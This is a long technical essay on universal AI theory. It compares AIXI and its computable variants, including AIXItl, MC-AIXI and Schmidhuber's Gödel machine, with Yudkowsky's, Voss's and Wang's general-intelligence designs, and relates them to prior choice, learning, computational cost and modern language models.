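This is the pair of environments in which the first action, here left or right, leads to a reward of 1 forever (heaven) in one world and 0 forever (hell) in the other. Over 1,000 cycles, the totals are:

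| First action | Total if left is heaven | Total if right is heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,000 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1,000 |
| Toss a coin | 500 on average | 500 on average |

However clever the agent is, it learns which world it is in only after making the one decision that matters. Tossing a coin avoids a guaranteed loss in either world but gives up half the reward in both.

AIXI would favor the world with the shorter program. If the programs have 10 and 11 bits, and no others matter, AIXI gives the first world a probability of 2/3. Going left then has an expected total reward of about 667, against 333 for going right. AIXI therefore goes left, and if the second world is the real one, it gets no reward for the rest of its lifetime. The two worlds are mirror images, so the extra bit reflects only how the machine happens to encode "left" and "right".

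Hutter could still offer a guarantee for restricted classes of environment. If some policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class without knowing which one it is in, then so does an agent that plans like AIXI but with a prior over that class alone. The guarantee covers repeated games and slot machines with fixed odds, but not Heaven and Hell or the class of all computable environments.

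### Pareto optimality

For the full class, Hutter relied on Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. A policy is **Pareto optimal** if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property because it has the highest possible weighted average and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that beat AIXI in this way would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible.

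Hutter considered Pareto optimality necessary for a good agent but not sufficient. In the Heaven and Hell example, going left, going right and tossing a coin are all Pareto optimal, because improving the result in one world always makes it worse in the other. A third action, waiting, that led to hell in both worlds would not be Pareto optimal, because going left is better in one world and no worse in the other.

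Even this minimal criticism of waiting fails once the class includes every computable environment. One of them sends the agent to heaven if it waits and to hell if it does anything else, so neither of the other actions is better than waiting everywhere. Leike and Hutter used this idea in 2015 to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments:

1. Suppose that policy B does at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one.
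2. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history.
3. Build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action, and 0 forever otherwise.
4. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter called such environments "buddy environments", since each policy has some that keep it from being Pareto dominated. The theorem makes Pareto optimality useless as an argument for AIXI, because an agent that ignores all its observations is Pareto optimal too.

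Hutter had also used a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. When the universal prior supplies the weights, the policy that meets this standard is the one with the highest Legg-Hutter score. The argument for AIXI then depends on those weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine.

### The machine decides the score

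Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice of machine could affect how agents ranked, and had discussed limiting the machine's complexity. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argued that some such limit is essential. He showed how to build a universal machine that turns the general test into a test of almost any single environment, such as a game of tic-tac-toe. The machine runs that environment when the program is the single bit 1, which gives the environment a weight of 1/2. If the program starts with one to ten zeros and then a 1, the machine does nothing. If it starts with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program normally.

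This machine is still universal, but all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. An agent's intelligence is therefore half its average reward at tic-tac-toe, plus at most 0.001 for everything else.

Hibbard had further doubts about favouring short programs. There is a good case for preferring simple programs in Solomonoff induction, where they are possible answers, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. Lucky first moves in a few simple environments could therefore count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones. Because infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of the score on any machine.

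Weighting all environments equally does not work either. Hibbard gave equal weight to every environment that has a fixed number of states and never returns to the same state. He proved that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. To see why, suppose the rewards are 0 and 1, and some action in some state earns 1. Another environment is identical except that this action earns 0. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before it takes the action, and it never returns to the state to use what it has learned. Its average reward for that step across the two environments is 1/2, and the same is true for every other step.

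Hibbard argued from the second law of thermodynamics that the physical universe satisfies the condition that no state returns. His result is a problem for Hutter's description of AIXI as the most intelligent "unbiased" agent. If a test has no bias towards environments in which the past is a guide to the future, learning gives no advantage and all agents score equally. A preference for simple environments is one such bias, and it is an assumption. Hibbard proposed writing the test environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum would prevent a few tiny programs from dominating the test, and the numerical operations would make the environments more like the physical world.

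Leike and Hutter took the argument further by showing what a bad machine can do to AIXI itself:

- **AIXI can score near the minimum.** Pick a policy that does extremely badly on the ordinary test. The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it for as long as the score depends on its actions, so AIXI also does extremely badly. The minimum is far worse than random behaviour, which scores 1/2 if the prior is suitably symmetric, because only an agent that seemed to be trying to lose reward would get the minimum.
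- **The test can be unfair to AIXI.** Leave AIXI on its ordinary machine and find its first action. Now build an environment that leads to hell after this action and to heaven after any other, and give it 99% of the weight in the test. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.
- **Doing nothing can be almost the most intelligent policy.** For any computable policy, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.
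- **All actions can look equally good.** Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide whether to swap the two actions at each step. Half the weight goes to a swap and half to no swap, so AIXI sees no difference between its actions, and every policy is optimal.

These machines are strange; on the last one, for instance, every program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But they all meet the formal definition of a universal machine, so excluding them requires some further reason.

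Leike and Hutter also showed that a computable policy can score as close to AIXI as one likes by storing AIXI's first actions. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, everything after the first 44 steps counts for less than 1% of the total. With four possible inputs per step, a table with about 10^26 entries could store AIXI's response to every possible history up to that point. Such a table exists, although nobody could fill it in because AIXI is uncomputable, and it would score almost as well as AIXI without planning or learning anything. A high score therefore requires neither Hutter's single principle nor Yudkowsky's many parts, which is a good reason to doubt that the score captures everything people mean by intelligence.

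### Attempts to justify the prior

Hutter had suggested in 2003 that one could regard AIXI as optimal "by construction". He compared it with a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds, assumes at first that all odds are equally likely, and maximises the expected winnings. Statisticians widely regard the exact solution to this problem as optimal, although it depends on the starting assumption. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, given the universal prior. The results of 2015 rule out the stronger claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent whatever machine defines the prior, but they do not refute Hutter's claim, which was always relative to a prior. Leike and Hutter therefore called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, though they allowed that it might still serve as a gold standard.

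*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares how different authors choose a universal machine. The choice rarely matters for results about complexity, but it matters a great deal for AIXI. In the Heaven and Hell example, a one-bit difference decided the first action.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by comparing how easily machines could simulate one another. He gave each machine a probability of simulating another, based on the length of the program it needed, and looked for a set of weights that this process would leave unchanged. Leike and Hutter called the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such set of weights exists.

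*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) averages over all universal machines instead of choosing one, using a second prior to weight them. Young proved that this produces exactly the same class of predictors as Solomonoff's, so the arbitrary choice moves from the machine to the weights. But as the predictor sees more sequences from the same source, the weights shift towards machines that predict them well, and the average extra error per sequence approaches zero.

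Young calls the equivalence only a "partial answer" to the search for natural machines. The results concern prediction, and they may not help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because everything the agent sees while obeying the dogma fits it perfectly. The agent would need records of what happened to others who disobeyed.

Another response is to add exploration until the prior no longer matters. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and on any universal machine it meets Hutter's weaker standard, which is that the average shortfall approaches zero. Leike and Hutter doubted that this standard was a good definition of optimality, because an agent can meet it while stuck in a trap, and the exploration it requires is dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors. It still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties,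 although every policy is Pareto optimal in the full class of environments.

*From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg-Hutter score more loosely, as a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. It accepts that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. As the tests become broader, AIXI must eventually outperform any such system, provided AIXI has received the same training data. The comparison has to be between learning methods, so AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, not with the finished model.

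The paper also considers limiting the score to tasks of present or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so a gentler option is to give them less weight, for example by choosing a different universal machine. This would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to put a lot of information about the human world into the prior. The equation would stay as short, but much of the complexity that Yudkowsky expected to find in the parts of a mind would be in the definition of the universal machine.

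## The place of learning in each approach

AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it has to learn everything it can do. In December 2000, Hutter treated this as a condition of being universal. The designer of a universal agent may assume only that the environment has some structure the agent can exploit. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted programmers to build much of the mind before it learned anything.

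### Updating is the whole mechanism

Most learning programs have a part that does the learning. Reinforcement learning programs around 2000, for example, typically kept an estimate of how good each situation was and adjusted it after each reward. Hutter objected that these methods worked only in restricted domains, explored poorly and learned more slowly than necessary.

AIXI has no separate learning component. Its equation stays the same, and only the history in it gets longer. AIXI learns only by eliminating the programs that predicted something other than each new observation. Hutter wrote in 2003 that no explicit learning procedure is necessary, because the universal prior converges to the true probabilities automatically.

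AIXI would have to learn abilities that designers usually supply, including language and image processing. If it saw a tic-tac-toe board through a camera and drew its moves on a screen, it would have to learn to see and draw as well as play. Hutter did not specify how it would store what it learned.

AIXI starts with a preference for environments with short programs, but this preference contains no information about objects, people or light.

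### Few interactions, unlimited computing time

Hutter measured the speed of learning in cycles of interaction, so an agent learns fast if it needs little experience, however long it computes between actions. He called this separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights behind the theory.

Hutter's example was RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the messages. Suppose AIXI gets the key and an encrypted message and has to produce the original. A short program can do this by finding the factors of n and then decrypting. AIXI gives short programs a high weight, so it needs very little information from its environment to learn this one.

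Running the program is the hard part, because trying every possible divisor of a 2,048-bit n would take up to about 2^1,024 steps. Faster methods exist, but Hutter thought no practical amount of time would be enough. Decryption is therefore easy for AIXI but practically impossible for a real machine that learns the same program.

According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a predictor could be efficient in both senses if there is a fast way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given time. This is a strong assumption, because much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to tell the output of a pseudorandom generator from real coin flips. These generators are short, fast programs whose output looks random, and a good estimator could tell the difference.

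### Prior knowledge as early input

A designer who already knows something about the environment does not have to build it into AIXI. Hutter suggested presenting it in the first few cycles, in any format. If z is this extra knowledge, the limit on AIXI's total squared prediction error falls from about ln 2 · K(μ) to about

ln 2 · K(μ | z)

where K(μ | z) is the length of the shortest program for the environment μ when the program can read z.

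Suppose the environment has a program of 1,000,000 bits, and a manual describes all but 1,000 of them. Reading the manual first reduces the limit from about 693,000 to about 693, ignoring the constant. Each of Hutter's inputs holds 2^16 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, so AIXI could read a one-megabyte manual in only about 122 cycles. It would also have to learn how to interpret the manual, but Hutter expected this to take only a few cycles if a short program can do it.

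The lower limit applies only to predictions. Hutter had already found in 2000 that K(μ) alone gives no useful limit on lost reward. In the earlier example of a 20-bit password, a note containing the password would leave almost nothing else to learn about the environment. Trying that password would be natural for AIXI, but no general theorem guarantees that it will.

Hutter also advised the teacher to start with simple tasks and reward roughly the better half of the agent's outputs, so that each reward carries as much information as possible. On average, a reward that comes half the time carries one bit, while one that comes one time in a hundred carries about 0.08 bits. Yudkowsky's plan for teaching the concept "five" also used a graded series of tasks, so both men expected a lot to depend on the teacher.

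### What Yudkowsky wanted in place first

Yudkowsky partly blamed AI's failures on "blank-slate" thinking, a criticism he took from Tooby and Cosmides. They had attacked what they called the Standard Social Sciences Model, in which the mind is mainly a general-purpose learner and culture supplies its contents. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had absorbed the same idea and so left out the machinery that makes human learning possible.

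Yudkowsky applied this criticism to neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the network's answers. He called such networks "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent. With enough computing power, one can train them on any problem where small changes lead gradually from bad solutions to good ones, but he did not think this made them minds. Early enthusiasts had said that neural networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He replied that they should have claimed, at most, the architecture of an earthworm's brain.

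The condition about computing power weakens Yudkowsky's argument against blank slates, because a generic method can handle a wider range of problems when more power is available. In the extreme case, AIXI has unlimited computation and can check every program, so it needs no gradual path to a good solution. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies only to blank slates on limited computers, and its strength depends on how limited they are.

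However, he did not want programmers to build in everything. He said the second-worst error in AI, after leaving out the lower levels of the mind, was to confuse what programmers can build in with what the AI must learn. He gave the example that human vision has innate circuits for edges, shading and motion, but none for butterflies. People learn to recognise butterflies by seeing some and forming a category.

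Yudkowsky saw two problems with a programmer writing the butterfly concept by hand. The AI may be unable to modify a concept it did not make, which he called "opacity". It would also miss the related things it would have learned while forming the concept, which he called "isolation". If the AI needed some ready-made concepts to get started, he wanted it to replace them with its own as early as possible.

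Learning is therefore a large part of his design too. He expected much of the work of building an AI to be getting it to form concepts, have experiences and acquire skills. He disagreed with Hutter about what a mind needs before it can start learning.

Yudkowsky's design relied even less on learning for the senses than human development does. He wrote that human genes specify an initial pattern of connections and a rule by which the brain wires itself, and that exposure to the stable features of the world completes the process. In his AI, programmers would write the finished sense directly. Later neural networks for vision instead learned their own detectors for edges and textures from images.

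### Voss and Wang also put learning first

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, gave innate structure a smaller role. He defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle, and judged a system by how well it acquires knowledge and skills rather than by how much it already knows or can do. His design, a2i2, had no databases of facts or programs for particular skills. Its single network could reorganise itself as it learned.

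Voss thought this flexibility would make a system worse at any single task. If the chess computer Deep Blue had also been designed to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, he wrote, it would not have become champion, other things being equal. He also thought a system must choose its own data. When people select and format the data beforehand, he argued, some of the intelligence is in the people rather than in the software.

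Voss also criticized the neural networks of his day. Most research on them focused on back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. He considered this a powerful method for learning from labelled examples but a poor one for learning continuously, one experience at a time. He objected to networks with a fixed structure too.

Wang built learning into his definition of intelligence. In Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, he wrote that to adapt is to learn from experience, on the working assumption that the future will resemble the past. A system with all the knowledge and resources it needed would have no reason to change. Hutter's AIμ illustrates this, since it knows the true probabilities from the start and has nothing to learn about how its environment works. AIXI has the same resources but does not know those probabilities, so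 it has to learn from experience.

| Design | In place before any experience | Left to experience |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The universal prior, the horizon and a reward input | Everything about the particular environment |
| Yudkowsky's design | Senses, memory and the processes that form concepts | Concepts, beliefs and skills |
| Voss's a2i2 | Senses, outputs and learning algorithms that share one network | Knowledge and skills |
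| Wang's NARS | A formal language, inference rules and a control method | Beliefs |

All four designs get their knowledge of the world from experience. They differ mainly in how much machinery they need for learning, and AIXI needs the least because it has unlimited computing time.

### Where learning from scratch fails

Hutter recognised that a real robot could not begin the way AIXI does. The robot could learn to look after itself when it comes to most faults, because a fault such as a worn joint makes it work less well and earn less reward. A battery is different, because the robot may work perfectly until the charge is almost gone, then stop for good and receive no further reward. Its rewards do not fall slightly beforehand to warn it, and after it stops it cannot learn from the mistake.

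Such a robot needs some built-in abilities, and Hutter admitted that they "may not be that rudimentary at all". Animals survive through reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards linked to the state of their organs, and a protected childhood. Simpler animals rely more on reflexes, while humans rely more on a long protected childhood. Hutter thought robot designers could choose from the same range of solutions.

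Early input might also help, since the first observations could include a warning about the battery. But the robot would have to survive long enough to learn what the warning meant, which a protected childhood allows. This concession brings Hutter closer to Yudkowsky, who thought a mind needs structure in order to learn, although Hutter's reason is that the robot needs structure to stay alive while it learns.

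Evolution was a more serious problem for Hutter's theory, because our genes may hold information that no short program could rediscover in a reasonable time. Engineers could copy that information from our genes or brains into an AI, but Hutter conceded that the theory would then leave out the important part of intelligence.

In terms of Hutter's distinction between data and computing time, what evolution gave us may be mostly saved computation. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, so knowing all of it could shorten the program for an environment by no more than about that amount. AIXI could therefore make up for the missing knowledge after a large but finite total of prediction errors. There is no comparable limit on the time a real computer would need.

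### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

AIXI contains no neural networks. In 2003 Hutter mentioned them only as a possible aid in processing inputs and outputs in any practical version of the agent. Researchers later connected AIXI and neural networks through compression.

A predictor can be used to compress text, and better predictions make the compressed file smaller. If a predictor gives the next letter a probability of 1/2, a standard technique called arithmetic coding can store that letter in about 1 bit. A letter with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits.

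Conversely, a compressor can be used to predict text, as Delétang and colleagues explained in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). If a compressor stores a text in 100 bits and the same text followed by the letter "a" in 101 bits, it has in effect given "a" a probability of 1/2. A perfect compressor, which stored each text in as many bits as its Kolmogorov complexity, would give Solomonoff's predictor.

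Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned mainly from text and has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that encode what a network has learned. It compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Training on text had evidently produced a predictor that could adapt to very different data.

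These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the files it compressed, so the model and a compressed file together are not a short description of the data. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses a method called prequential coding, which avoids sending the trained model:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained copies of a learning program.
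2. The sender encodes the next item using the program's current predictions.
3. The receiver decodes the item, and both copies train on it in the same way, so they stay identical.
4. They repeat this until the receiver has all the data.

This gives an upper limit on the complexity of the data D:

K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T)

T is the learning program, K(T) is its length before training, and L(D; T) is the total number of bits the sender uses to encode the items. For example, if a 50,000-bit learning program encodes a million bits of data in 300,000 bits, the data have a description of at most 350,000 bits. Standard methods for training networks are short programs, so K(T) is small.

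The total includes the penalty for all the poor predictions the program makes before it has learned much. To keep the total low, it has to learn from few examples, which is another form of Hutter's data efficiency. But a network can still miss simple patterns. For instance, a short program can print the digits of π, but a network that sees only the digits may not learn to predict them.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, trained networks directly on Solomonoff's task. They ran randomly generated programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and the networks learned to predict the output one symbol at a time. The network is not given the program that produced a sequence, so to make the best predictions on average, it has to weigh the programs that fit the sequence so far, as Solomonoff induction does. The results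 suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies from this kind of data.

Such a network learns in two ways. Training changes its parameters, and once they are fixed, the network still adapts to each new sequence as it reads it, which researchers call in-context learning. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, training builds an inference procedure into the network's ordinary computation, so the network does not have to search through programs each time. The paper also gives limits on the errors of imperfect predictors and proves that the part due to the approximation cannot be made smaller in general.

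Language models make the old dispute over learning and built-in structure harder to decide. In-context learning corresponds to AIXI's updating, since the network revises its predictions as evidence arrives. Training creates the structure that later learning depends on, a job Yudkowsky gave to evolution or to programmers. A language model therefore has a great deal of structure before it reads a user's first sentence, but it acquired most of that structure by learning.

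He had also noticed a property of neural networks that helps explain why this works. Changing one random bit in ordinary program code usually causes a crash, while a similar change to a network has a much smaller effect. Small adjustments can therefore gradually improve a network, which makes it easier to train. AIXI can search through fragile programs because it checks them all, but a real computer needs to reach a good program through gradual improvement.

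Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this view, pointing out that training a network to predict does not by itself favour short programs. The assumptions that determine what the network learns come from its architecture and its data. In the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the algorithmic structure came from the universal machine that generated the data. More computing power helps a network fit the same data better, but it does not change which patterns the data favour.

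This objection seems right about Solomonoff's prior, which nobody has put into an ordinary language model. It is less of a problem for the claim that learning can replace built-in structure, because the training data are part of the network's experience. Text written by people contains knowledge that took them, and evolution before them, a long time to acquire. Training a model on it is much like giving AIXI a huge z in its first cycles, except that training takes a lot of computation. It is still unclear how much structure the architecture has to supply. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open how far today's network designs are accidents of history and how far predicting language requires them.

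### Universal AI and current systems

*From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, presents the link between trained predictors and AIXI as a reason to think current methods could achieve a great deal. It cites work showing that most of AIXI's difficulty could, in principle, move into the predictor. It describes these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

They also concede that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. In their account of recent progress, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three a year, largely because of many small improvements. Researchers found most of these without deriving them from AIXI. The theory has been more useful for explaining, after the fact, why training a large predictor might produce general abilities.

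The paper is also sceptical of search without built-in guidance. Adding computing power to brute-force search fails on almost every problem beyond toy examples, including chess. Progress has come from better priors, rules of thumb and shortcuts that narrow the search. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a practical mind needs structure. But the paper adds that a large enough model can store solutions from earlier computation in its pretrained prior, so programmers don't have to supply all the structure.

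Current systems also need far more data than AIXI but far less computation. Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction errors of any method, averaged over all computable environments, but it needs unlimited computation. Language models run on real computers, but some collections of their training text have reached three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. If it does, Hutter's measure of learning will matter more to engineers.

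AIXI also never stops learning, because every observation becomes part of the history it uses. *From AGI to ASI* lists continual learning among the weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning. In 2002, Voss made a similar criticism of systems that learn in one batch and then cannot adapt without retraining. Researchers built today's language models with the methods he criticised: back-propagation, fixed networks and data selected by people. He underestimated how far these methods could go, but he correctly identified the difficulty of learning continually, which remains one of their weaknesses.

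## What limited computation does to each approach

Hutter's measure of learning counts interactions but ignores the computation between them, which the blueprint authors saw as the main difficulty. On the AGI mailing list in 2002, Goertzel accepted that AIXI would be intelligent by almost any definition that involves maximising something. But in the posts collected in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, he called the theory "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", since AIXI may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. On this view, those resources would remove almost all of the design problem, which is to get useful intelligence out of limited time and memory. Wang had already made working within such limits part of his definition of intelligence.

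Hutter answered that unlimited computing power is no use until somebody has defined the problem, as is also true of driving a car, and that AIXI's equation defines it. He conceded that he seemed to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", but he thought that reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" was a real result. His position is compatible with Goertzel's doubt that anyone could compute what the equation defines.

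### How AIXItl chooses an action

A computer can produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Limiting the running time of the programs in the universal prior works for prediction, but Hutter had found by 2000 that it fails for AIXI. His computable variant, AIXItl, therefore searches through policies instead of environments.

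AIXItl considers only policies of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each policy outputs an action and a rating, which is its own estimate of the total reward to come. Any program can print a large number, so Hutter required a proof that the policy never overrates itself:

w ≤ V, after every possible history

Here w is the rating, and V is the reward that the universal prior predicts if the policy stays in control. The algorithm then works as follows:

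1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a fixed length, l_P bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Stop any program that takes more than t steps and set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest rating.
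5. Add the new observation and reward to the history and go back to step 3.

Suppose there are four policies, all short and fast enough:

| Policy | Reward the prior predicts | Its own rating | Proof that it never overrates itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | Short enough |
| B | 20 | 5 | Short enough |
| C | 10 | 30 | None, because it does overrate itself |
| D | 25 | 25 | Longer than l_P |

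AIXItl takes A's action, although B and D would both do better. In the next cycle, it compares the ratings again and may switch to another policy.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any policy within the limits whose ratings can be justified by a short enough proof. The guarantee covers only the reward that can be proved for a policy, which may be much less than the reward the policy would get. Hutter said that if some program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. This holds only if the program also has such a proof for its ratings.

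### The cost

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. With l = 100 bits, there are about 10^30 policies to run. If each takes a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second needs about 40 billion years to choose one action. A 100-bit policy is only as long as about 12 characters of text, which is far too short to be useful.

The proof search takes even more computation, on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and l_P has to be larger than l because a proof about a program must include the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10^301 strings to check. AIXItl runs this search only once, but Hutter acknowledged that it would take far longer than all the later cycles in any reasonable lifetime.

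Another member of the mailing list estimated that the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AI on ordinary chips. The figures above make that hard to believe for AIXItl itself. If it had to act once a second on the same computer, AIXItl could run about 10^12 policies, which limits l to 40 bits, or five characters. The estimate is more plausible for a system that doesn't check every program.

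Hutter hoped in 2000 that a direct implementation might work in toy environments, such as repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma. He expected it to be very difficult to remove the factor 2^l without giving up universality.

### Good policies that AIXItl cannot use

Hutter listed several kinds of policy that AIXItl would miss. Some never overestimate their expected reward, but the proof of this is very long or doesn't exist. Others find good actions quickly but need an unreasonable amount of time to justify them. He doubted that a sophisticated policy could produce good actions without any justification, but accepted that the justification might not be expressible as a number. A chess master, for example, can explain why a move is strong without proving anything about expected reward.

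A large neural network has the same problem, because it may act well even though nobody can prove much about its future rewards. If rewards are never negative, any policy can pass the test by always rating itself 0, but AIXItl does not use that policy when another has a higher rating.

Switching between policies also causes problems. One policy may steer a chess game into a position that only it can play well, and a different policy with a higher rating may then take over. Hutter thought switching policies between separate games would do little harm, but he had no general solution for switches in the middle of a game.

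### A game that AIXItl may never learn

An online post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a simple game. The agent sees a random-looking string of 512 bits and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string whose hash is the first string. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Pressing 1 always pays a dollar and pressing 0 pays nothing, whatever the strings are. A person would learn to press 1 after a few rounds.

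AIXI should learn this too. The shortest explanation of the history is that each round has a random 256-bit string, the agent sees the string's hash first, and pressing button 1 gives a reward. When a new 512-bit string appears, AIXI can check that it is the hash of a 256-bit string, because it has unlimited computing time.

AIXItl can't check this, since finding the matching input could take about 10^77 attempts. It also can't assume that one exists, because almost no 512-bit strings are hashes of 256-bit strings, and a policy's rating must be valid even after histories in which the new string is not a hash. A policy can still justify a rating with programs that treat the present round as an exception, but a program that makes an exception for the string may also make one for the reward. On some universal machines, the shortest such program may reward pressing 0 in this round, and AIXItl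 would then press 0. The next round brings a new string and the same problem, so the agent never learns from its mistake.

A commenter objected that the hash has no bearing on the reward, and that if AIXItl failed here, it would also have to fail with random noise. But noise is a much worse explanation of this history. Describing two unrelated strings takes 768 bits per round, while describing a string and its hash takes 256. After ten rounds the noise explanation is 5,120 bits longer, so its weight is negligible. The post's author instead replied that if a reliable test showed that the new string was not a hash, an agent would have good reason to suspect that the game had changed, and that AIXItl treats the lack of a proof like the result of such a test.

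The argument is informal, and it doesn't establish that AIXItl fails on any particular machine. It does identify a real weakness in relying on proofs. A person would conclude that the new string is probably a hash because all the earlier ones were. This is reasoning under logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about facts that would follow from what one already knows if one had time to work them out. AIXItl has no method for it. (Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to AIXItl concerned a different weakness, its inability to see itself as part of the world.)

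### Levin search and the Gödel machine

AIXItl shares the factor 2^l with an older method, Levin search, published by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−length). If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds the answer in about 2^l · t steps. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. Hutter noted that researchers had already used Levin search successfully on a variety of problems.

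An agent usually can't check whether an action is good before taking it, so AIXItl needs proven ratings. Levin search doesn't need them because it can test the answer directly.

Hutter also designed a solver for well-defined problems that nearly removes the multiplying factor. According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, it is as fast as the fastest solver for a class of problems, except for a slowdown factor of at most 1 + ε, where ε can be any positive number, and an added constant that may be huge. If the constant were 10^300 steps, the solver would be impractical even with a slowdown of only 1%.

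Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could reduce such constants by rewriting itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, combined Hutter's aim of provable optimality with the blueprint authors' aim of self-improvement. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. It works in three steps:

1. It starts with an ordinary program for acting, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own starting code, the rewards, the cost of computation and anything known about the environment.
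2. While the first program acts, the other looks for a rewrite of the code, together with a proof that making the rewrite now will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore fails the test if it brings a small gain now but prevents a much larger one later. For this reason, Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

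AIXItl tries every possible proof, while the Gödel machine uses a form of Levin search to try short programs that write proofs, which can be much faster. Checking all strings of 1,000 bits is infeasible, but if a 50-bit program can write the right proof, the search needs only about 10^15 times that program's running time. The search still depends on a short program existing, and the original searcher has to find the first proof before the machine can speed anything up.

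By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system that includes arithmetic has true statements it can't prove, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must ignore some useful rewrites. A real one must also ignore rewrites whose proofs it can't find in time. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, because he thought humans could not do much without a proof either. That is unconvincing, since engineers routinely adopt improvements because they work in tests. Yudkowsky's seed AI would do the same, for example by measuring how fast a new algorithm retrieves a concept. It could therefore use many improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore, but it might also accept a harmful one.

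### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues gave up universality and built the first feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI, replaces both halves of AIXI's equation.

For learning, it averages over prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. Such a tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, it might predict a 1 with 90% probability if the last bit was 1, and otherwise use the bit before that as well. Context tree weighting computes the average exactly over all trees up to a chosen depth, with more weight on simpler trees. The time per cycle does not grow as the history gets longer.

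The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of checking them all. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples actions more often if they have looked promising so far. In the largest test, a version of Pacman, a complete search four steps ahead could have up to about 10^31 branches, whereas the agent ran 500 simulations per action during learning.

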